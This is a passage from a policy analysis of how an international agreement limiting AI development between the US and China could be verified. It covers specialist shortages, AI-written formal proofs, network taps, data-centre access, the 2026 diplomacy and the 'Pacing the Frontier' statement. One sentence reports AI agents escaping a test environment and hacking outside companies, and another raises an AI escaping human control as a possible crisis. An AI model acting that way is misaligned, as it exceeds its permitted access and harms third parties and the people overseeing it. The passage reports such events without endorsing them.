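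Verification does need people with rare combinations of skills, but mostly in a few senior roles. A network tap involves optics, FPGAs, cryptography and security, and a team can hire a different person for each. It still needs someone who can see, for example, that an engineer's small change to the timing of data packets has given the Prover a way to send hidden messages. Existing engineering teams suggest that the field needs something closer to perhaps ten such designers and a hundred specialists with more ordinary skills than to a hundred brilliant generalists.

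Salaries are harder to judge without knowing what employers have offered. Suppose the 50 people in the field cost $250,000 each per year, as in the earlier estimate, and employers must offer $300,000 to attract ten more. The new staff would cost $3 million. If the existing staff demanded the same terms, their raises would add $2.5 million, bringing the cost of ten extra people to $5.5 million, or $550,000 each. That is more than twice the old rate, but $5.5 million is only about a tenth of what Longview directed to all its causes in 2025. More funding would still add staff, though fewer than if each new person cost $250,000.

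Even if the US chip industry does end up short of 157,000 workers, doubling the AI verification field would take only 50 people, about 0.03 per cent of that number. The field could recruit them despite a national shortage by finding people who want a change, some of whom might accept lower pay because they care about the subject. Cankaya's list of wanted recruits includes "high-frequency trading hardware specialists" and independent hackers, as well as founders, salespeople and diplomats.

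The time newcomers need to become useful depends on the skill. David Autor, an economist at MIT, told journalists that a new field always produces a scramble for talent, but that most AI tools do not take years to learn, whereas training surgeons or nuclear engineers takes five to ten years. The journalists found a similar view in an older report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which found little evidence of a large AI skills gap in the US, except possibly in highly specialised roles such as research scientists. That report covered the general AI workforce during the Biden administration, so it is weak evidence about hardware security in 2026, but Autor's distinction still applies. An engineer who has built FPGA taps for a stock exchange might learn what AI verification needs in months, but a new graduate would probably need years to become so skilled at attacking hardware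 that their failure to break a device would be evidence of its security.

Funders are trying to speed this up. After the San Francisco workshop, its organisers offered research grants with quick decisions, Coefficient Giving recruited for an incubator for new organisations, and a group in Cambridge, England, planned a week-long hackathon where participants could meet funders and employers. IFP offered $10,000 for successful project proposals, plus help finding money and a team. These programmes should be good at finding people who already have most of the skills, but a week is too short to train anyone in chip attacks. Kahl argues that chip companies prolong their own shortages by demanding experience that few people get a chance to gain, although retraining engineers from related fields is difficult and doesn't always work. A verification start-up with a one-year grant has even less reason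 than a large chip company to spend a year training someone.

Economists usually judge whether workers are scarce by looking at wages and vacancies. If specialists are scarce, employers raise their offers and still can't fill the jobs. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were all hiring in May 2026, but this proves little because healthy organisations hire too. Better evidence would be how long their posts stayed open, what they paid, and why candidates refused. If a think tank loses its preferred engineer to an AI company that pays twice as much, its immediate problem is money. If it matches the offer and still finds nobody after a year, the problem is a shortage of people. Cankaya's statement that talent and funding are both bottlenecks is compatible with either case.

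The evidence for a talent shortage that money can't fix is strongest for experienced hardware attackers and people who can lead a whole design. It is fairly weak for network engineers, FPGA engineers and cryptographers. Higher pay should attract more people in these fields within a year or two, unless every employer in the wider market raises its offers at the same time.

### How far AI systems can replace specialists

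AI has already changed the supply of one kind of specialist work, formal verification, which used to be so slow that engineers reserved it for small, very important programs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), which took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

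The project started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that looks for crashes by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such tests can miss the one input that causes a crash, whereas a proof covers every input up to a chosen size. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote about 1.5 million lines of proof for each library. No human team could review that much, but none needs to, because a small, separately verified program checks each proof. If the AI makes a mistake, the program rejects the proof and the AI tries again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had explained that this is why proofs suit AI systems so well.

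The comparison with seL4 makes the new method look somewhat better than it should. The seL4 team proved that the kernel behaves as its specification requires, which is much more than proving that a program won't crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs are narrower, covering 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux.

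Other results still suggest that the gain in speed is real. Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort in 2024 to do the same. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual work in translating verified software from one proof language to another. At that rate, 20 person-years of work would take about three weeks, although verifying a new kernel is harder than translating existing material.

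AI also needs less supervision than it used to. Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that an earlier version of Claude could complete many difficult steps but still needed an expert as a "project manager". The company's later *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest parts of the work and open it to non-experts. Someone still has to decide what to prove. In Theorem's project, people defined the specification once and AI did the repeated work.

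AI systems that write proofs could remove much of the need for human proof writers in AI verification. A small team could specify that a network tap must output nothing except fingerprints and let an AI system write the proof. Machine-checked proofs suit rival governments unusually well because each can run its own checker on the same proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. AI should also help with ordinary software and circuit designs, but it makes attackers more productive too. Anthropic's researchers say AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so a Verifier's code will face more attacks than it would have a few years ago.

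Physical attacks are harder to automate. To test a secure enclosure, someone may have to drill into it, cool it, disturb its power supply or probe the wires of a chip, and a failed attempt may destroy the sample. An AI system can suggest attacks and analyse the measurements, but the laboratory still needs equipment, spare chips and people who can use them. A software proof offers little protection here because it assumes that the hardware works properly. For example, a proof that assumes reliable memory would not cover Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same part of a computer's memory so often that nearby bits change.

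More AI would not remove the wait for new hardware either. It can speed up chip design, but a factory still has to make the chip, and even a perfect proof about the design cannot show that the factory followed it. *Research Note* expects manufacturers to need at least a year of preparation before they could start making taps for copper cables, partly because the companies that make the connecting chips would have to add new interfaces. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore avoids newly designed chips where possible. It also assumes that full protection against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, and relies partly on cameras, guards and random inspections. This reduces the need for some rare engineers, because guards and inspectors are much easier to recruit, but the host government has to let them in.

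People will probably be needed for longer to judge ambiguous results. Suppose an American AI system concludes that a mismatch in a Chinese data centre was deliberate. Chinese officials could not check that conclusion the way they could a proof, and they would have good reasons to distrust it. They would want their own experts to examine the evidence, and the American government would want the same if the positions were reversed. Better AI could help both teams analyse the data, but each government would still have to find people it trusted who understood the system well enough to disagree with the AI.

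## The view that political demand is the limit

Governments will look for verification specialists once they have an agreement to check, but no deal between rival states yet requires either side to prove what it does with its AI chips. This lack of demand could also explain the shortages of money and specialists. Donors hesitate to pay for devices that nobody may ever use, and few customers means engineers are reluctant to leave good jobs for the field.

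An agreement would set the requirements that engineers have to build to. In recomputation, for example, about 300 random re-runs give a 95 per cent chance of catching a Prover who fakes one segment in a hundred. A 99 per cent chance takes about 460 re-runs, or about 4,600 if the Prover fakes only one segment in a thousand. Engineers can't work out the right number themselves, because it depends on how much undetected cheating governments would accept. Until governments decide, engineers have to guess how fast and cheap the system must be.

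An agreement could also open real data centres to the people designing the tools. Amodo's pilot uses a single rack, so it can't show how a network tap would behave among tens of thousands of chips running secret work. The owners of large data centres have little reason to let outsiders experiment there while nobody requires them to prove anything. A treaty or law could change that and also require someone to buy the finished devices.

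### Physical access in place of technology

If political demand is the limit, more of it should speed progress even with the same budgets and staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the best reason to think it would. The two MIRI researchers asked how countries such as the US and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Many of the ideal technical methods did not exist yet, but the researchers concluded that access to data centres could often replace them.

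For example, a Verifier could find out where a country's AI chips are by sending people to count them and install cameras. This requires no new chips, so the Verifier need not wait for secure location verification.

Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside. The group could still run an existing model, but it would be hard for many groups to train a new one together. A group that produces 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes each, sends out 0.4 megabytes a second. Groups that train a model together must repeatedly exchange gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per correction, a full set of gradients takes up 200 gigabytes. A link capped at 10 megabytes a second would easily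 carry the text but would need more than five hours to send the gradients once, and a training run may require thousands of exchanges. Developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, so a cheat could train faster than these figures suggest. Still, Scher and Thiergart think the limits would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to monitor the hardware but would not need to see the code.

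Access can also make a weak method stronger. Power readings alone probably won't show what chips are doing if a state is trying to disguise it. But if the Prover lets the Verifier see its code for a while, the Verifier can record the readings that known programs produce and compare later readings with them.

Access cannot replace everything. Recomputation still needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, so inspectors might have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. That would require many more inspectors and much more patience from the host. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research first. They still think countries could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very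 soon, though the methods that are ready are mostly intrusive.

This is good evidence that political will could achieve a lot with present technology. It is weaker evidence that political will is the scarcest input, because Scher and Thiergart assume a substantial amount of it from the start. They also say the US would not need an agreement if export controls and strong cybersecurity preserved its lead, because it could then control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation, at least for a time. American officials seem to prefer something like this. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

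### Why governments refuse access

The access that reassures one government can expose another government's secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to judge whether a state is complying, but what they see may also reveal weaknesses that their own government could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is therefore possible only if

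access the Verifier needs ≤ access the Prover can tolerate.

In the test-ban talks of early 1963, for instance, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the US wanted seven.

The size of the gap depends partly on the technology. Daley describes Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in one place and look different from civilian buildings, so a rival can learn a lot about them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may have to enter the factory to find out which, where they could also see unrelated commercial secrets.

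AI data centres fall somewhere between the two. Large ones are fairly easy to find, but one cluster may serve a chatbot, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency, and it looks much the same from outside whoever is using it. To check a limit on training, a Verifier might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. Daley points out that the Verifier could then learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

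Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily close the gap. Suppose State B improves its software so that it can detect an undeclared training run from weekly power totals instead of hourly ones. It now needs less access. But the same software may also infer from those totals how often State A's leading laboratory starts an experiment, so State A will want to share less. State A also has to consider what State B could learn from stored data in five years, with much better AI. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict its data, the restrictions leave its rival less certain, and the rival asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

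Daley's proposed remedy is partly technical. Monitoring should reveal whether a state is complying and nothing else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow verification tasks. According to Daley, whether this can be done for large AI data centres against a state opponent is still conjecture. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore a political obstacle that engineers may be able to reduce, and that work needs money and specialists even while no government is asking for the result.

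### Who decides what is good enough

Even a well-tested system will miss some violations. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that politicians decide how much of that risk is acceptable. Scientists can measure how often an instrument fails and estimate what it would cost to evade it. Their findings rule out some positions, but people can usually accept them and still either support or oppose a treaty.

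Nuclear testing is an example. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed favourable conditions for the cheat and argued that any chance of success made a ban unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other evidence. Both sides made technical claims about a real method, but the science alone did not settle which standard to use.

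A limit on AI training would cause similar arguments. State A could break its promise with a thousand H100s, too few for satellites to find reliably. A minister who wanted the agreement might argue that such a small violation would hardly change the balance of power, while an opponent who accepted the same test results could call the whole agreement unverifiable. They would also have to decide how quickly the regime must catch a violation, since a warning that arrives after State A has trained and copied the model may be too late. As training methods improve, a run under the limit could produce a model that the limit was supposed to prevent.

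Research can still narrow the disagreement. Daley wants specialists to attack proposed systems under conditions both sides have agreed on in advance, and to publish the remaining uncertainty as a range. That would make it harder for an opponent to invent a new technical objection each time a deal came close, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Daley also argues that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. Daley considers a fairly modest agreement in which the US and China declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, but neither has to stop. Each gives up some secrecy in return for a warning about the other, which is attractive if both expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. But if the US is ahead and thinks a lead of a few months could become permanent, a warning would help China catch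 up, and the US would have no reason to take part however good the monitoring was. On this argument, political demand depends heavily on what leaders believe about the race, and a better network tap may do little to change those beliefs.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House, concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both the US and China at present. The US hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from an international limit. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

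### The diplomatic record of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments discussed AI around each meeting. Other governments and the United Nations issued their own statements in November, but none of these talks or statements created a duty to verify.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Closest provision to verification | Duty to verify? |
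|---|---|---|---|
| May | US and China agreed in Beijing to hold talks on AI safety | None | No |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Each side reports its own incidents | No |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No |
| 20 November | US Treasury Secretary described an understanding on humans and military AI | None | No |
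| 23 November | UN Secretary-General called for a global framework within a year | Independent oversight | No, it was only an appeal |

The May talks revived an earlier effort. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks ended with the change of US president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of how the two governments handle AI. Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former officials expected the talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason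 for the US to take part, but on Coe and Vaynman's account, this kind of exposure makes governments refuse access.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The US kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen that issue, so it was not offering the concession that might have persuaded China to accept something more intrusive.

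Both governments accepted the channel within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes their almost identical announcements of a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) adds that the next round would take place in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

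The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it relies on each government to report its own accidents. If State A hides one, the channel gives State B no new way to find out. The basic arrangements also seem unsettled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

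Bessent described somewhat broader plans on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would be useful in a later agreement, because two governments can hardly verify a safety test if they disagree on what it involves. But neither government would gain access to the other's models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place.

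The presidents' remarks in Shenzhen the following week were further apart than Bessent's speech had suggested. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The promise would be unusually hard to verify, because an attack that a human approved may look the same from outside as one that a computer launched alone, and a military command system is one of the last things a government would show a rival.

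The Paris Call came closer to outside checking but lacked the signatories needed for a deal between rivals. France, Canada and four other countries signed it, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can presumably decide when testing is appropriate.

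The most ambitious request came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such oversight could include verification, but a Secretary-General can't impose it.

This record supports the view that political demand is very weak between the two countries whose agreement would matter most. They are willing to talk, and by late 2026 they had agreed to warn each other about accidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

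### Could demand appear suddenly?

Weak political demand today does not mean that demand will stay weak after an accident. Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. This could be a frozen financial system, a misused autonomous weapon or an AI system that escapes human control. They point to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and to the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08.

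These examples show that a crisis can create demand quickly, but not that one is necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits the pattern less well, because governments concluded it after decades of work on how to verify it. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19, that a disaster may not produce cooperation. An AI disaster might even weaken demand for a joint limit if each side blamed the other and tried to develop its own defences faster.

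If demand does appear suddenly, the binding constraint will change just as suddenly. Suppose that after an accident the US and China have six months in which both would sign almost any reasonable agreement. A device that takes two years to develop and test would be useful only if work on it had started at least 18 months before the accident, when it had no customer and demand would have seemed the obvious problem. Wilkinson and colleagues find that responses to crises work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring equipment already exist, and they recommend drafting treaty texts and investing in hardware for governance in advance. So someone can believe that politics prevents an agreement now and still want to fund research.

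Demand may also be low partly because the tools are missing. Governments rarely ask for something they believe is impossible, and some of the experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought hardware-based verification between states might be impossible. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China would refuse an agreement because it objects to outsiders seeing model weights and training processes. A tool that checked a training run without revealing either would remove much of that objection. They say the US would refuse because it sees no need to limit its own companies by treaty. Better tools would not change that, although they might matter to a later president who wanted a limit.

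Domestic law already creates some demand. California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will go further by requiring a form of AI verification. Its law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

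Domestic audits will probably need much less technology than a treaty would. A state government can question a company's employees, demand documents and impose fines, and it doesn't have to assume that a hostile intelligence service is helping the company. An auditor may therefore accept signed records that a determined country could forge. Scher and Thiergart note that many verification methods suit both domestic and international rules, so some of the work should carry over. Proposals to track exported chips could also create demand, at least for location verification.

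A US executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release, so that agencies can test them in secret for dangerous hacking abilities. Asia Society sees this as a step towards treating such models as strategic technology.

Asia Society also doubts that stronger political will would be enough. It argues that in both the US and China, the people who understand advanced AI models usually lack authority, and the agencies with authority lack the expertise. CAISI has more experience testing these models than any other US civilian office, but it can't block a release. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because of his earlier work for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China also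 has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of advanced AI.

This is partly a shortage of specialists inside government and partly a failure to give them power. Political leaders could give them power without new research money, but Asia Society expects even a loose set of technical channels and limited safety measures to take at least one to two years. If Trump and Xi unexpectedly agreed in Miami to cap training runs, it is unclear which office in either capital would decide whether the agreement needed 300 re-runs or 4,600.

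## The view that working tools would create demand

Perhaps governments don't ask for AI verification because nobody can yet offer it. A leader who believes a rival could cheat unseen has little reason to pursue an agreement, and may never raise the idea. On this view, once engineers show that a check works, politicians will start to consider deals they used to dismiss, so money for engineering will also create political demand.

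This view has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that working tools would lead governments to make agreements they would otherwise never seek. The weak version is that demand may arise for some other reason, such as an accident, and that the tools must be ready when it does. The weak version could be true even if no leader ever changed their mind because of a tool.

### How verification could change a government's choice

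Harack and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They argue that better verification widens the range of agreements a government can realistically consider, deters violations, and gives a state that complies a way to prove it.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much difference detection can make. Suppose, with invented figures, that mutual restraint is worth 3 points a year to each state, a race is worth 1, and racing while the other side holds back is worth 5. If one state catches the other cheating, both race from then on. A year of cheating gains 2 points, and exposure costs 2 points in every later year. Let q be the chance that the Verifier catches a year's cheating, and δ the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one. All the later losses together are worth 2δ/(1 − δ), so restraint pays if

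q ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

A patient state with δ = 0.9 will hold back even if the chance of exposure is only 11 per cent. At δ = 0.6 the chance has to be 67 per cent, and below 0.5 even certain detection isn't enough.

Harack and colleagues also point out that fairly impatient states can still cooperate if they detect and answer violations quickly. A state with δ = 0.5 over a year has a δ of about 0.94 over a month, so a 6 per cent chance of detection at each monthly check would be enough. All this assumes that neither side expects to win outright before the other can respond.

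Harack and colleagues think the tools are within reach. In July 2025 they rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement immediately, and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
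| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A cap on training runs would be a rule about computing in data centres. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify such rules "within a few years", using special network hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. They deliberately chose unfavourable assumptions: that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. This makes their forecast more credible than one that assumed easy conditions. But it depends on serious effort, which has hardly begun, judging by how few working prototypes exist a year later.

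Harack and colleagues also say that none of this will happen without political will. This is a problem for the strong claim, because tools on the scale of a treaty would then need some of the demand they are supposed to create. Prototypes need much less demand, and a convincing one might lead a government to pay for a larger trial, which might then lead it to negotiate.

### Why safety research may not be enough

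Robert Trager, the second author of the Oxford study, gives governments another reason to want verification. He argues that without it, competitors may trade gains in safety for better performance. Harack and colleagues cite his earlier work on this trade-off.

Suppose a new technique halves the risk of a serious accident at any given level of capability, for example from 10 per cent to 5. A developer could keep the lower risk, or build a more capable model that brings the risk back to 10 per cent. If a rival chooses the second option, the cautious developer falls behind. Both might prefer to keep the extra safety, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so if it has no way to check.

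It is uncertain how much of any safety gain developers would give up in practice, because a company that would pay for its own accidents has a reason to keep some of it. Still, a government that already funds safety research could reasonably fund verification to protect the results. The argument will persuade only leaders who worry about accidents at least as much as about losing the race.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

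On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international programme to build the tools, both technical and for governance, that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development that AI itself carries out.

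They did not ask anyone to slow down now, set no threshold, deadline or budget, and did not mention verification by name. Amodo, which builds verification tools and would benefit from such a programme, took the request to include verification tools. That seems fair, since Nolan reported that experts think the companies want government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and bind every company at once.

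The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of that day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. By 4 August there were more than 1,300. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an early count by company:

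| Company | Signatories | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Most employees did not sign, but many may never have considered it, and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the staff campaign's request as companies. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording of the request it endorsed.

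Several signatories gave reasons close to the weak claim. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to build the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination" and added that the world might never need it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later moved to Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement did not go far enough and complained that its mild wording hid the danger that AI could destroy civilisation.

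The order of events also fits the weak claim better. Axios traced the growing support to alarming disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a global mechanism to pause development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, and the statement followed a week later. Fear had created some demand, at least inside the industry, while the signatories were still complaining that the tools did not exist.

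### Washington's response

The White House does not appear to have answered the statement directly, although Altman had told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development. On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies to review a framework for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that participation would be voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish the details. A secret arrangement between a government and its own companies could improve domestic testing, but China would have nothing to check.

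Some politicians were more receptive. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) records that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the petition. In September, the main sponsors of three state AI laws asked the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify, according to the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). State lawmakers can pressure companies this way but can't negotiate with the Chinese government.

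On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump then accepted that AI needed some regulation, without giving details, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted safeguards and a meeting with industry leaders, but feared losing the American lead. *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September and still opposed a slowdown. He argued that strict rules could let China overtake the US.

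Verification could answer only part of that objection. If Trump fears that China would race ahead while American companies held back, proof that China was holding back too should reassure him. An equal slowdown might preserve the American lead, although that would give the Chinese government a strong reason to refuse. Verification would not address the objection if Trump wants the lead to grow.

### Research that both countries could trust

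A device that satisfied the US government might be useless to the Chinese government, because neither trusts advanced equipment made by the other. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Simpler devices are easier to inspect, and the two countries might make them together in an older chip factory.

The Safe AI Forum, which brings together Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues first consider how to turn broad goals into claims specific enough to check. A promise to "develop AI safely" is too vague, but a Verifier could in principle check that no training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP. They then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based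 verification. These seem to correspond roughly to inspection, cryptography and data-centre hardware.

Their proposal for "mutually trusted R&D" concerns how to develop such methods so that both countries could accept them. Joint work could let each side examine a design before its government had to depend on it. But it could also show each side how to defeat the device, so the partners would need to decide early what to share. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) consider verification one of the areas of AI safety more suitable for cooperation between rivals, and cite joint US-Soviet experiments on nuclear verification as a precedent.

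Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon this could work. Some methods are more mature than others, and practical arrangements will need more research, tests, and contact with officials and companies. Shih and colleagues present the work as preparation for more capable AI, which is much closer to the weak claim than the strong one. Neither government has to adopt their ideas. But Chinese and Western specialists did work together on the problem, even though participants at the Berkeley workshop had found almost no treaty-oriented verification community in mainland China.

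### Would ready tools sway leaders?

The Berkeley participants disagreed about this, so even some people working on the tools doubted that finished ones would change leaders' minds. Their doubt is modest evidence, because engineers have no special insight into what a president will do. Trump's remarks are more direct evidence against the strong claim, since his main stated concern was the race with China rather than the difficulty of catching cheats.

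Governments have also shown little interest in methods that are already available. Harack and colleagues rated agreements to pool AI resources as verifiable in 2025, and inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately if a host country let them in. The US and China have agreed to neither. A supporter of the strong claim can reply that the methods now available for checking limits on AI are too intrusive, and that governments would be more interested in a discreet and reliable tool. That may be right, but nobody can test it until such a tool exists.

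History offers some support for both sides. Harack and colleagues write that, on a pessimistic reading, states have never accepted significant limits on an important military technology that had no substitute. Yet they also credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Tools may affect what an agreement covers more than whether leaders want one. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks, according to an article in War on the Rocks. An early AI agreement might similarly cover large data centres and leave out the small ones that inspectors can't reliably find.

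Better monitoring could even reduce demand if it made governments more guarded, as Daley fears. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he thought foreign powers could use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime. Harack and colleagues say the danger depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond compliance, and how much foreign spies already know. For instance, a Verifier would like to know where every chip is, but an army that depends on those chips will want to hide them. The strong claim that working tools would create demand is most plausible for tools that answer one narrow question and reveal almost nothing else.

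The same problem applies to the weak claim, though to a lesser degree. If State B publishes better methods for finding secret data centres, State A may start hiding its sites years before anyone proposes a treaty. But the weak claim can hold even if the tools persuade nobody, as long as there is a reasonable chance that leaders will want an agreement later and the lead time is longer than they will be willing to wait. Harack and colleagues estimate that serious work on implementation must begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification of AI rules is possible. Wolfe wrote in July 2026 that many experts thought an explosive acceleration in AI progress was plausible within two years.

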